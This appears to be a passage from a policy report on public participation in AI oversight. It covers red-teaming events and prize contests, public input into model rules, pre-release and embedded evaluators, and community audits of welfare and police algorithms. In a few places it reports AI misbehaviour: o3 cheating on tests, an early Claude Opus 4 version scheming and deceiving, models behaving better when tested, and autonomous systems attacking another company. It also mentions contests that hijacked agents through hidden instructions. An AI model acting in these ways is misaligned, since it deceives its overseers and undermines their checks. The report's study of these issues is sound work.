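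The developer was thus helping to judge complaints about its own product, which looks like a conflict of interest. It also meant that the people who accepted a complaint had the authority to act on it, and they did so during the event. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recounts that OLMo readily gave him legal advice and summarised laws that did not exist. The judges wanted more examples than his first eight. He supplied 20 in all and won the prize for the best single submission, and the Allen Institute added a warning to the model's card that OLMo is no substitute for a qualified professional.

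The warning about legal advice in OLMo's model card is the clearest documented change to come out of any of these events, but OLMo itself could still give the same bad advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning substantially reduces the likelihood that responsible users will repeat the mistakes of lawyers who have filed invented cases in court. That seems optimistic, because lawyers use products built on models and probably never see the model cards. A developer choosing a model for a legal product might see the warning, so it has some value. The change also partly corrected an oversight, because the Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in other documentation that it had not given participants.

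The judges could also change the rules, and did. At first they rejected reports that rested on a single failure, which frustrated participants, so they began offering $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. Participants then submitted so many variations on getting around the model's refusals that, at the end of the first day, the judges withdrew the $50 prize for those. One security engineer complained about the original rule and then about the withdrawal, but after several conversations with the judges he learned to build a systematic case. He won $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

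Shea-Blymyer also noticed that on the second day submissions had to be in English, because the judges were short of time and struggled to grade Japanese and Korean. The rule was understandable, but it excluded any flaw that appears only in another language.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledged problems with the event, which they had put together in three months on four separate pieces of software. While reading reports, they discovered that the event was running OLMo's safety filter on a more permissive setting than they had expected. Participants did not know this, so some of the flaws they found may have come from the event's set-up rather than the released system. McGregor and colleagues drew mostly practical lessons: organizers should give participants a template and examples of good reports, let them label the model's answers themselves, and avoid claiming that a model is fit for a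 use unless someone on staff can judge complaints about that use. For example, a lawyer has to be available if the model gives legal advice.

The organisers later drew a more uncomfortable lesson, which AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* sets out for the third edition. They had assumed that the test results on the model card were accurate, but participants found that some of the tests were faulty and could give false assurance about how the model behaved. Finding such faults is about as much as anyone could ask of outsiders at such an event.

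### The American report that nobody published

In the autumn of 2024 Humane Intelligence ran a nationwide exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could enrol in the online round. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), written in part by organisers of the exercise, reports that 457 people did. NIST set the scenarios, in which participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide.

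The organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise that October, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Participants attacked office software with built-in AI, which four companies or other owners had volunteered. They also had to judge whether NIST's own list of AI risks was a useful guide for testers. Their answers could have improved a government document that many companies consult.

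The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 people attended and found 139 new ways to make the systems fail. The results never came out officially. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the group's report on the vulnerabilities had not been published. The public learned of the work from *Wired* in August 2025.

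The Decoder attributes the silence to political pressure. The participant hints at the same cause, noting that it was January 2025 and inviting readers to "draw your own conclusions". A new president took office that month, so the timing fits. But changes of government also stall reports for routine reasons, and neither the date nor the hint shows who made the decision. The Decoder notes that new federal guidelines nevertheless called for this kind of testing.

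Whatever the reason, the participants had no way to get their report released. Kennedy and colleagues call the results of the Arlington exercise "scientifically significant" but do not give them in their short paper, and they describe the government partner only as "undisclosed". They also argue that working with a public body helps civil society keep its power to set the agenda, but their own American case is poor evidence for that, because a public body set the scenarios and the findings were not released.

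### Singapore's regional exercises

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gave participants a bigger role at the start. For its exercise in late 2024, also with Humane Intelligence, it recruited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and more than 300 people took part online. Before the testing, the experts met in virtual workshops and identified the three kinds of bias that most concerned them in each country. India's experts added caste to the list and South Korea's added physical appearance, both of which an American company working alone might well have missed.

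The experts then spent half a day testing four models, writing as ordinary users would rather than as attackers. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* reports 1,335 successful attempts to draw out a biased answer, 86 per cent of which needed only one message. Of the successful attempts, 69 per cent were in regional languages and 31 per cent in English. IMDA took this as a sign of weaker safeguards outside English, but warned that the testers' language skills had affected the numbers. The split alone shows little, because it also depends on how many messages people wrote in each language. If 70 per cent of all their messages were in regional languages, for example, the models would have done about equally badly in both.

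IMDA published its method, planned to turn the data into standard tests, and encouraged other countries to run similar exercises. It reported no commitment by the four developers to change their models. It also sought ways to automate the testing, because human testing is expensive. Automated tests can run on every new model, unlike a half-day workshop, but they will keep measuring the biases that 54 people thought of in 2024.

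A second exercise in 2026 brought together more than 80 participants from 14 countries to test whether AI apps would leak protected data. One early observation supports the case for local testers. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), testers needed over an hour to extract the data from one app in English but got it at once from the same app in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. This is a single example, and IMDA promised a full report later in the year. The apps were simulations built for the contest, so no company had a faulty product to repair, and developers of real apps would have to read the results and check their own.

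### Prize contests and their sponsors

The biggest recent events have been online contests with cash prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran one in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as its main sponsor. Participants tried to get AI agents (models that can use software tools as well as talk) to break their rules in 44 specified ways. According to Gray Swan (2025), about 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and all 22 models failed many times.

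Gray Swan named 15 of the models and published how often attacks on each succeeded, from about 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of conversations. This is an advance on DEF CON in 2023, because customers can compare models and companies whose models rank poorly have a reason to improve. Seven models stayed anonymous at their developers' request. The developers that co-sponsored the contest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, received all the attack data.

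A later Gray Swan contest drew over 400 participants, who made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents through instructions hidden in the material they were processing. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reports that participants hijacked all 13 models at least once, some far more often than others. CAISI will get the data and use it to improve its tests. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money.

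These contests are the strongest case for public red-teaming as a way to discover failures. Hundreds of skilled people working for weeks will try things that a company's own staff did not think of, and a company that receives every successful attack can train its next model against them. But the sponsors decide what counts as a failure, and they want to know whether agents obey their rules, so contestants get no points for showing that a rule is unfair to the people the agent deals with.

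### Spectacle, unpaid work and education

Critics often complain that public red-teaming is mostly a show. In 2023 about 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened, and the director of the White House science office spent an hour trying out the tasks. The publicity was useful, since the companies signed up only once the White House was involved. The 2024 event, which CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls "less flashy and more procedural", produced the documented change. Two events are too few to show whether publicity gets in the way of results, especially as the second had a single developer that wanted complaints.

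*What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports that Humane Intelligence's researchers said public red-teaming is no substitute for other measures. It also notes that the first event covered only text, not images, audio or video. Politicians or companies that treat a contest as proof that a model is safe are claiming more than the organisers did.

Some figures support the complaint about free labour. In 2023 the only prizes were three graphics cards worth $4,500 each. If every participant sat for one session, they gave 1,870 hours in total, nearly all of it unpaid. Gray Swan's 2025 contest paid $171,800, which is under $3 for each successful attack. Only 161 of its thousands of participants received any money, and the top ten took almost a third of it. The companies got data that would have cost them far more to commission. This is close to what Sloane and colleagues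 called "participation as work".

Still, most participants understood the arrangement and presumably enjoyed it. They could test commercial models without breaking the terms of service and risking their accounts. Gray Swan's top ten participants also got fast-tracked job interviews. The exchange looks worse when organisers present it as giving the public a say, because hobbyists who like a puzzle can more easily work unpaid than people harmed by an AI system.

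How much these events gained from diversity depended on how they were organised. SeedAI flew 220 students from 18 states to the 2023 event, which probably made the crowd much more diverse than at a typical hacker convention. In 2024, McGregor and colleagues admitted that they had managed to judge every report partly because the participants had such similar backgrounds. A more varied crowd would have raised problems that the judges could not assess. Singapore benefited more from its testers' differences because it first asked them what to look for and had people who could read the answers.

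Such events could plausibly educate the public, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do. The organisers report that students at the trial events had fun, and both the security engineer and Shea-Blymyer clearly learned a lot in two days. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, also see value in using red-teaming to teach people the limits of AI tools, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*. Testing participants' knowledge before and after an event would be cheap.

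### No duty to fix anything

None of the organisers' accounts describes a developer that promised in advance to fix the flaws participants found, or to hold back a model until it had fixed them. The 2024 event came closest, because its judges ruled on every report and could amend the model card. But the judges did not settle what a developer should have to disclose, how soon, or which flaws it should be responsible for reducing.

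There are decent reasons not to require companies to fix every accepted finding. Some failures are probabilistic, so a developer can make them rarer but not eliminate them. For others, people disagree about whether the output is a failure. McGregor and colleagues mention depictions of religious figures that are taboo in one culture and celebrated in another, so fixing the output for one group of users would make it worse for another. A strict requirement might also backfire, because companies volunteer for these events and could stop taking part or press the judges to accept fewer reports.

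Those reasons don't apply to a duty to answer. A company could agree beforehand to reply to each accepted finding by a set date, under its own name, and to say whether it had fixed the problem, reduced it or decided to leave it. Participants would still have no decision power, but they would know what had happened to their work, and others could judge the company's reasons.

Buyers can put pressure on vendors that participants can't. The US Defense Department ran a pilot with Humane Intelligence on AI for military medicine and expected the findings to lead to tests for future vendors, CDO Magazine reported. Such tests give a vendor that wants the contract a reason to fix the failures they find, even if no law requires it. But the department, not the patients, decides which failures are serious enough to lose a vendor the sale.

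Timing also limits participants' influence. Singh and colleagues concluded that red-teaming can do more while a system is still being developed than after it has been built. Public events have mostly tested models that people were already using, so a serious finding could at best lead to a correction. Companies let some outsiders test models before release, but they choose those testers and usually bind them by contract.

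## Public input projects and outside testers at AI companies

AI companies also involve outsiders earlier, when they write the rules for a model's behaviour and when they test the model before release. They mostly ask members of the public about the rules and hire or host specialist organisations for the testing. In both cases, the company decides what to do with the results.

### What people inside the labs reported

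For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about how AI companies involve the public. The interviews lasted an hour each and took place between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine interviewees worked at AI companies, from start-ups to very large firms, and three were outside experts on participation. The researchers all worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that takes no money from technology companies.

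Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed could list participation methods they had heard of but had little to report about their own company's use of them. The practice they mentioned most was asking outsiders, generally specialists, for feedback on a product. The researchers had recruited people known to be interested in participation, partly through their own contacts, so typical employees had probably seen even less of it. Groves and colleagues concluded that the companies' piecemeal efforts gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies.

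Twelve interviews can't establish that AI companies across the industry did little to involve the public, and the team accepted that companies might have run projects the interviewees didn't know about. The interviews also predate the best-known public input projects. They are more useful for explaining why companies did so little. Participation took time and money, few staff were trained for it, and it was nobody's job. Staff who wanted it often had to argue that it would raise revenue. One employee of a large company recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, which suggests that somebody had decided the answer before asking.

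General-purpose models made public consultation harder. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company saw no use in it. Product teams got clearer answers because participants knew what the company was building, but by then the company had already decided to build it.

### Anthropic's public constitution

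Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023 the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write one. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

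Staff removed statements that were hateful, repetitive, off topic or technically infeasible. Of the rest, they kept those with broad support in both opinion groups that the software had found among the voters. This prevented a bare majority from writing the rules, but it also excluded any statement the groups disagreed on, including one that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Groups with unusual needs face a similar problem when organisers choose questions by popular vote, as the EU's AI Office did in the Code of Practice meetings.

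About half of the public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each version. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and that the model trained on the public version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

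Anthropic did not turn the publicly guided model into a product. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. This is good evidence of influence, because the company named the experiment as the source. But its staff chose that principle, and the announcement did not explain why they had left out the rest. In January 2026, after asking outside experts for comments, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document written by its staff.

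### OpenAI's comparison of public views with its rules

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically, and said the results would not bind it. In a more developed project, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), the company compared the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

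OpenAI chose prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree and showed participants four possible answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings, without having read the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

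The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that this model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the rules. If the model favoured some answers simply because people tend to like them, the figure overstates how well the written rules match public opinion.

A researcher and several automated systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. OpenAI warned that the public was less likely to change rules high in the Spec's hierarchy, especially platform-wide rules, which OpenAI enforces most strictly.

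The update left out two things that many participants wanted, erotica for consenting adults and political material tailored to particular audiences. The reviewers had a strong argument against the political material. Participants considered each prompt in isolation, so they had no reason to consider that a tool able to write one persuasive message can write a million. They might well have agreed if asked about this, but OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them, which it acknowledged as a limitation.

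In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, a plan the company later postponed. The announcement matched what survey participants had wanted, but Altman justified it on the principle of treating adults like adults and did not mention the survey, so the participants should not be credited with the decision.

Groves and colleagues class surveys as non-participation, the bottom group on Arnstein's ladder. That seems too harsh here, since Arnstein counted surveys as consultation and OpenAI changed some of its rules. Anthropic let participants propose principles but tried most of them only in a research model. OpenAI was changing the rules for its products, but participants could only react to examples the company had picked.

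### The ethics board at Axon

Some companies appoint outside advisers to a standing ethics board. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set one up in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed.

In the spring of 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, that May, the company announced that it would develop such drones anyway, to protect schools. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and Axon paused the project at about the same time.

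The resignations probably helped stop Axon after the vote had failed to, because they embarrassed a company that had used the board as a sign of its good faith. But members could apply this pressure only once, and by resigning they left Axon without most of the advisers who were willing to object.

### Contracts for testers

Before releasing a powerful model, the main AI companies usually let a few specialist organisations test it. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit focused on AI risks, OpenAI listed both among the testers of its o3 model, along with the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and the company Pattern Labs.

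In exchange for this access, testers accept limits on what they can say publicly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints parts of its contracts. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

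OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Some review is justified because a report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon might itself contain useful instructions. But the approval clause OpenAI published does not name the grounds for refusal, so a tester with an embarrassing result had to trust the company not to block publication. OpenAI also offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.

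### Short testing windows in 2025

METR got an early version of GPT-4.5 only a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. In April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a forthcoming model for safety, compared with months for GPT-4.

METR had the same complaint about o3, which came out that month. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR expected "higher performance" with more effort to draw out the model's abilities. METR had caught o3 cheating on tests to raise its score. It thought other kinds of hostile behaviour were unlikely but possible, and wrote that its set-up "would not catch this type of risk". OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

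When testing is rushed, a reassuring result is less reliable than an alarming one. Even an afternoon's test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a tester who finds nothing may only have run out of time. A company under pressure to release the model has little reason to pay for a second attempt.

Outside testers have had some influence. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, METR and others spent several weeks reviewing how OpenAI had estimated the danger the model would pose if someone retrained it to do harm. OpenAI changed its method as a result, published which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had declined the others. Participants in public red-teaming events have mostly not received this kind of response.

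In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use by its own staff. Anthropic kept training the model, judged from its own tests that the problem was largely gone, and released a later version in May. The advice may well have mattered, but Apollo could not have stopped the release if Anthropic had rejected the advice.

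### Why the testers wanted to work inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses much of the danger, even if testers have plenty of time. A company's staff may use a model for months before the public does, and the model could do serious damage in that time. Many risks also depend on the company's practices, such as whether anyone monitors the model and how staff respond to warnings. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

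An incident in 2026 strengthened this argument. OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose much too early in development for tests of a final version to catch it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

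### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details but cannot veto their reports. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) treated this as the main news.

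A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings. OpenAI gave each organisation a defined task, and it can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

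| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Other evaluators at Anthropic | Less than METR has | More limited rights than METR has |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
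| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Editorial control, subject to redactions; no results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| METR at OpenAI | Data and model versions from one very large training run | OpenAI's general terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's general terms; the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

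Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level'" access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

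OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought it fell well short of Altman's promise. He was right about both. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no access to the company's chat would learn little about the company.

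The rules on conversations also limit what Apollo can publish. If an engineer tells Apollo's team that colleagues switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, for example, Apollo cannot report this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A rule like this is sensible, because the engineer might be mistaken, but it also makes it fairly easy for OpenAI to keep a fact out of a report when that fact exists only in people's memories. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

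Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe its working conditions as essential. The right is an improvement on the contracts OpenAI published a year earlier, which made their own terms confidential. Transluce will also report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and whether this affected its findings.

The ban on public reporting about internal-only models is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the exercise. Evaluators began working inside companies largely because a model can be dangerous before its release, but Transluce can report publicly only on released models. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read them.

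### What the redactions removed

METR has already tested its right to publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster.

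That may be true, and publishing instructions for faster AI research would be hard to justify on safety grounds. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see. METR partly addressed this by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

An earlier exercise, in February and March 2026, had gone more smoothly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, because a company could lose much more if rivals learn how it speeds up training than if the public learns how it looks for misbehaving models.

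METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. NPR reported that METR's work on the speed-up had led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

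In May, before it had staff at Anthropic, METR (2026) judged that the corresponding section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Like the judges who added a warning to OLMo's model card, METR got a company to correct a document. This influence is modest, but companies use risk reports to explain why they think it is safe to proceed.

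Access to internal systems also lets testers find faults that nobody could find from outside. METR's *Updates* reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research, revealed more.

### Money and friendships

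Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But it pays Accenture, a consultancy, to do some of the evaluating. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture also owned Intellera, one of the consultancies that helped run the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better.

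The evaluators at OpenAI differ on this too. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He thought Goodfire's work looked much like a contract job for OpenAI. Such work could still make training safer, but it gives the public little independent information.

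Critics also worry about personal ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR was too close to the company, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. An accountant with similar friendships at a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

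METR's November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote, weaken the charge about independence but not the one about authority. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to suggest that its host company had missed its own warning threshold.

### Whether an evaluator can hold back a release

None of the terms that the companies and evaluators have announced lets an evaluator delay or stop a release. The comparison with banks does not hold here, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and their regulator can order the bank to change what it does. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI runs for four months and Transluce's for six weeks, and both need OpenAI's consent to continue.

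The closest thing to a check on releases is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to delay them. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to the committee, and can raise concerns with it directly if that fails. This gives Transluce's findings a better chance of delaying a release than a public report alone would. But the committee makes the decision, and it is part of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

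One argument against giving evaluators a veto is that six unelected people from a private organisation would decide when hundreds of millions of users get a product. Another is that companies choose their evaluators, so a veto would give them a strong reason to choose lenient ones. A regulator that appointed the evaluators and acted on their findings would avoid both problems, but AI companies could easily outbid it for the experts it would need.

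Giving these evaluators a veto would do little for most people affected by AI. METR, Apollo and Transluce mainly look for models that deceive, sabotage or escape control, and nobody has asked them to check whether a model treats tenants or welfare claimants fairly.

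## Audits carried out by or with affected people

A participatory audit can check whether a particular system is fair to the people applying for welfare, a job or police protection, something evaluators inside AI companies do not check.

Audits by or with affected people take three main forms. The body that runs a system can audit it with affected people taking part, a community group can audit it from outside without permission, or users can collect evidence of the errors they run into. All three require the same five steps.

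| Step | Affected people at the table | Community group outside | Users collecting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The organiser decides what is open to discussion | The group chooses | Users choose, often after one striking error |
| Gaining access | The organiser decides what to show | The group uses interviews, public data and access laws | Users see only what the system does to them |
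| Testing | The organiser's staff usually run the tests | The group tests whatever data it can get | Users repeat an input or pool their cases |
| Publishing | The organiser can hold results back | The group publishes freely | Users publish freely |
| Getting a response | The organiser decides | The organiser can ignore the findings | The organiser can ignore the findings |

An invited group depends on the organiser's goodwill at every step. Outside groups and users can ask what they like and publish what they find, but they rarely see the system's data without the organiser's help, and they can't make anyone fix the system.

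### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare office began designing Smart Check, a model that would score each new application for benefits and send the suspicious ones to investigators. Caseworkers were already choosing whom to investigate, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators could demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and an investigation could delay payment, so the city hoped to investigate fewer people and choose them more accurately.

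The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In autumn 2021, about two years into the work, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, and explained the data, the variables and their analysis of bias. Two more meetings followed, and in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

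The council gave several reasons. Some variables, such as age, seemed discriminatory, and it objected that the city was using people's data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also thought that scoring everyone was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The model might have caught more cases than the 3 per cent figure suggests, because it was meant to detect serious errors of any kind, including honest ones, but an honest mistake on a form is weak grounds for a fraud investigation.

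The city removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and the finished model used 15. Participants had more influence here than in most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues surveyed, but the city rejected the main request, which was to stop.

The Participation Council then stopped engaging with the project and played no part in the tests that followed. In May 2022 the city found that its first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Staff then reweighted the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had made significant errors and more weight to Western applicants who had done so. Afterwards, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

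The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, did not. He pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. The Participation Council had first heard of the project well over a year earlier.

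In the pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications while an employee reviewed the same ones. The city wanted to know whether the model was free of bias and better than caseworkers at finding problem applications. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than intended and was no better at picking the right ones. The bias had also changed direction, and it now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

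According to a more positive account from the city's side, published on Openresearch.amsterdam in July 2024, the model appeared to beat the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict, because a model that flags more people without choosing them better will produce more false alarms. The journalists' account is better supported, since they published their code and data and the city-side account gives no figures.

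Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the elected council agreed in April 2024. He later said it would have been "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias in the algorithm. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

The Participation Council got what it had asked for, 20 months late. Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role in development and notes that the elected councillors shared the Council's concerns. But the pilot results better explain why the city dropped the model. If it had proved unbiased and accurate, the city would probably have kept it, even though the objections about privacy and proportionality would have been just as strong. The advisers' influence is clearest in the variables the city removed.

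De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may be right that nothing would have persuaded the council, but its members had warned of discrimination before the city ran its first test, while the professional reviewers approved the project. The city spent an estimated €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

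The advisers' departure may also have led the city to miss a bias in the pilot model. The journalists found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not checked for. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, so she might well have suggested checking for it. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

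### Auditing Spanish police risk scores from outside

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, the police fill in a questionnaire, and a system called VioGén calculates her risk of being attacked again. The score determines how much police protection she gets. VioGén was monitoring 106,972 active cases at the end of September 2026, according to AIthropology Lab's *Who bears the burden of proof* (2026).

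In 2018 Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, offered the interior ministry a free and confidential internal audit of VioGén, the police risk algorithm, but the ministry never approved it, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Eticas then spent seven months auditing VioGén from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of more than 27,000 survivors of domestic violence.

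Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) draws on phone interviews with 31 women who had gone through the system, a survey of seven lawyers, and conversations with two representatives of the foundation. More than 80 per cent of the women described problems with the system's questionnaire. Many had answered it straight after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack while answering and went to hospital. The police had not told 35 per cent of the women their score. Nearly half judged their experience negatively and 19 per cent positively.

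These women were recruited through a survivors' network, so, as Eticas acknowledged, the percentages may not hold for everyone in VioGén. But the women identified problems that statistical checks would miss. For example, if a woman in shock gives confused answers, even a perfectly calibrated formula will produce a bad score.

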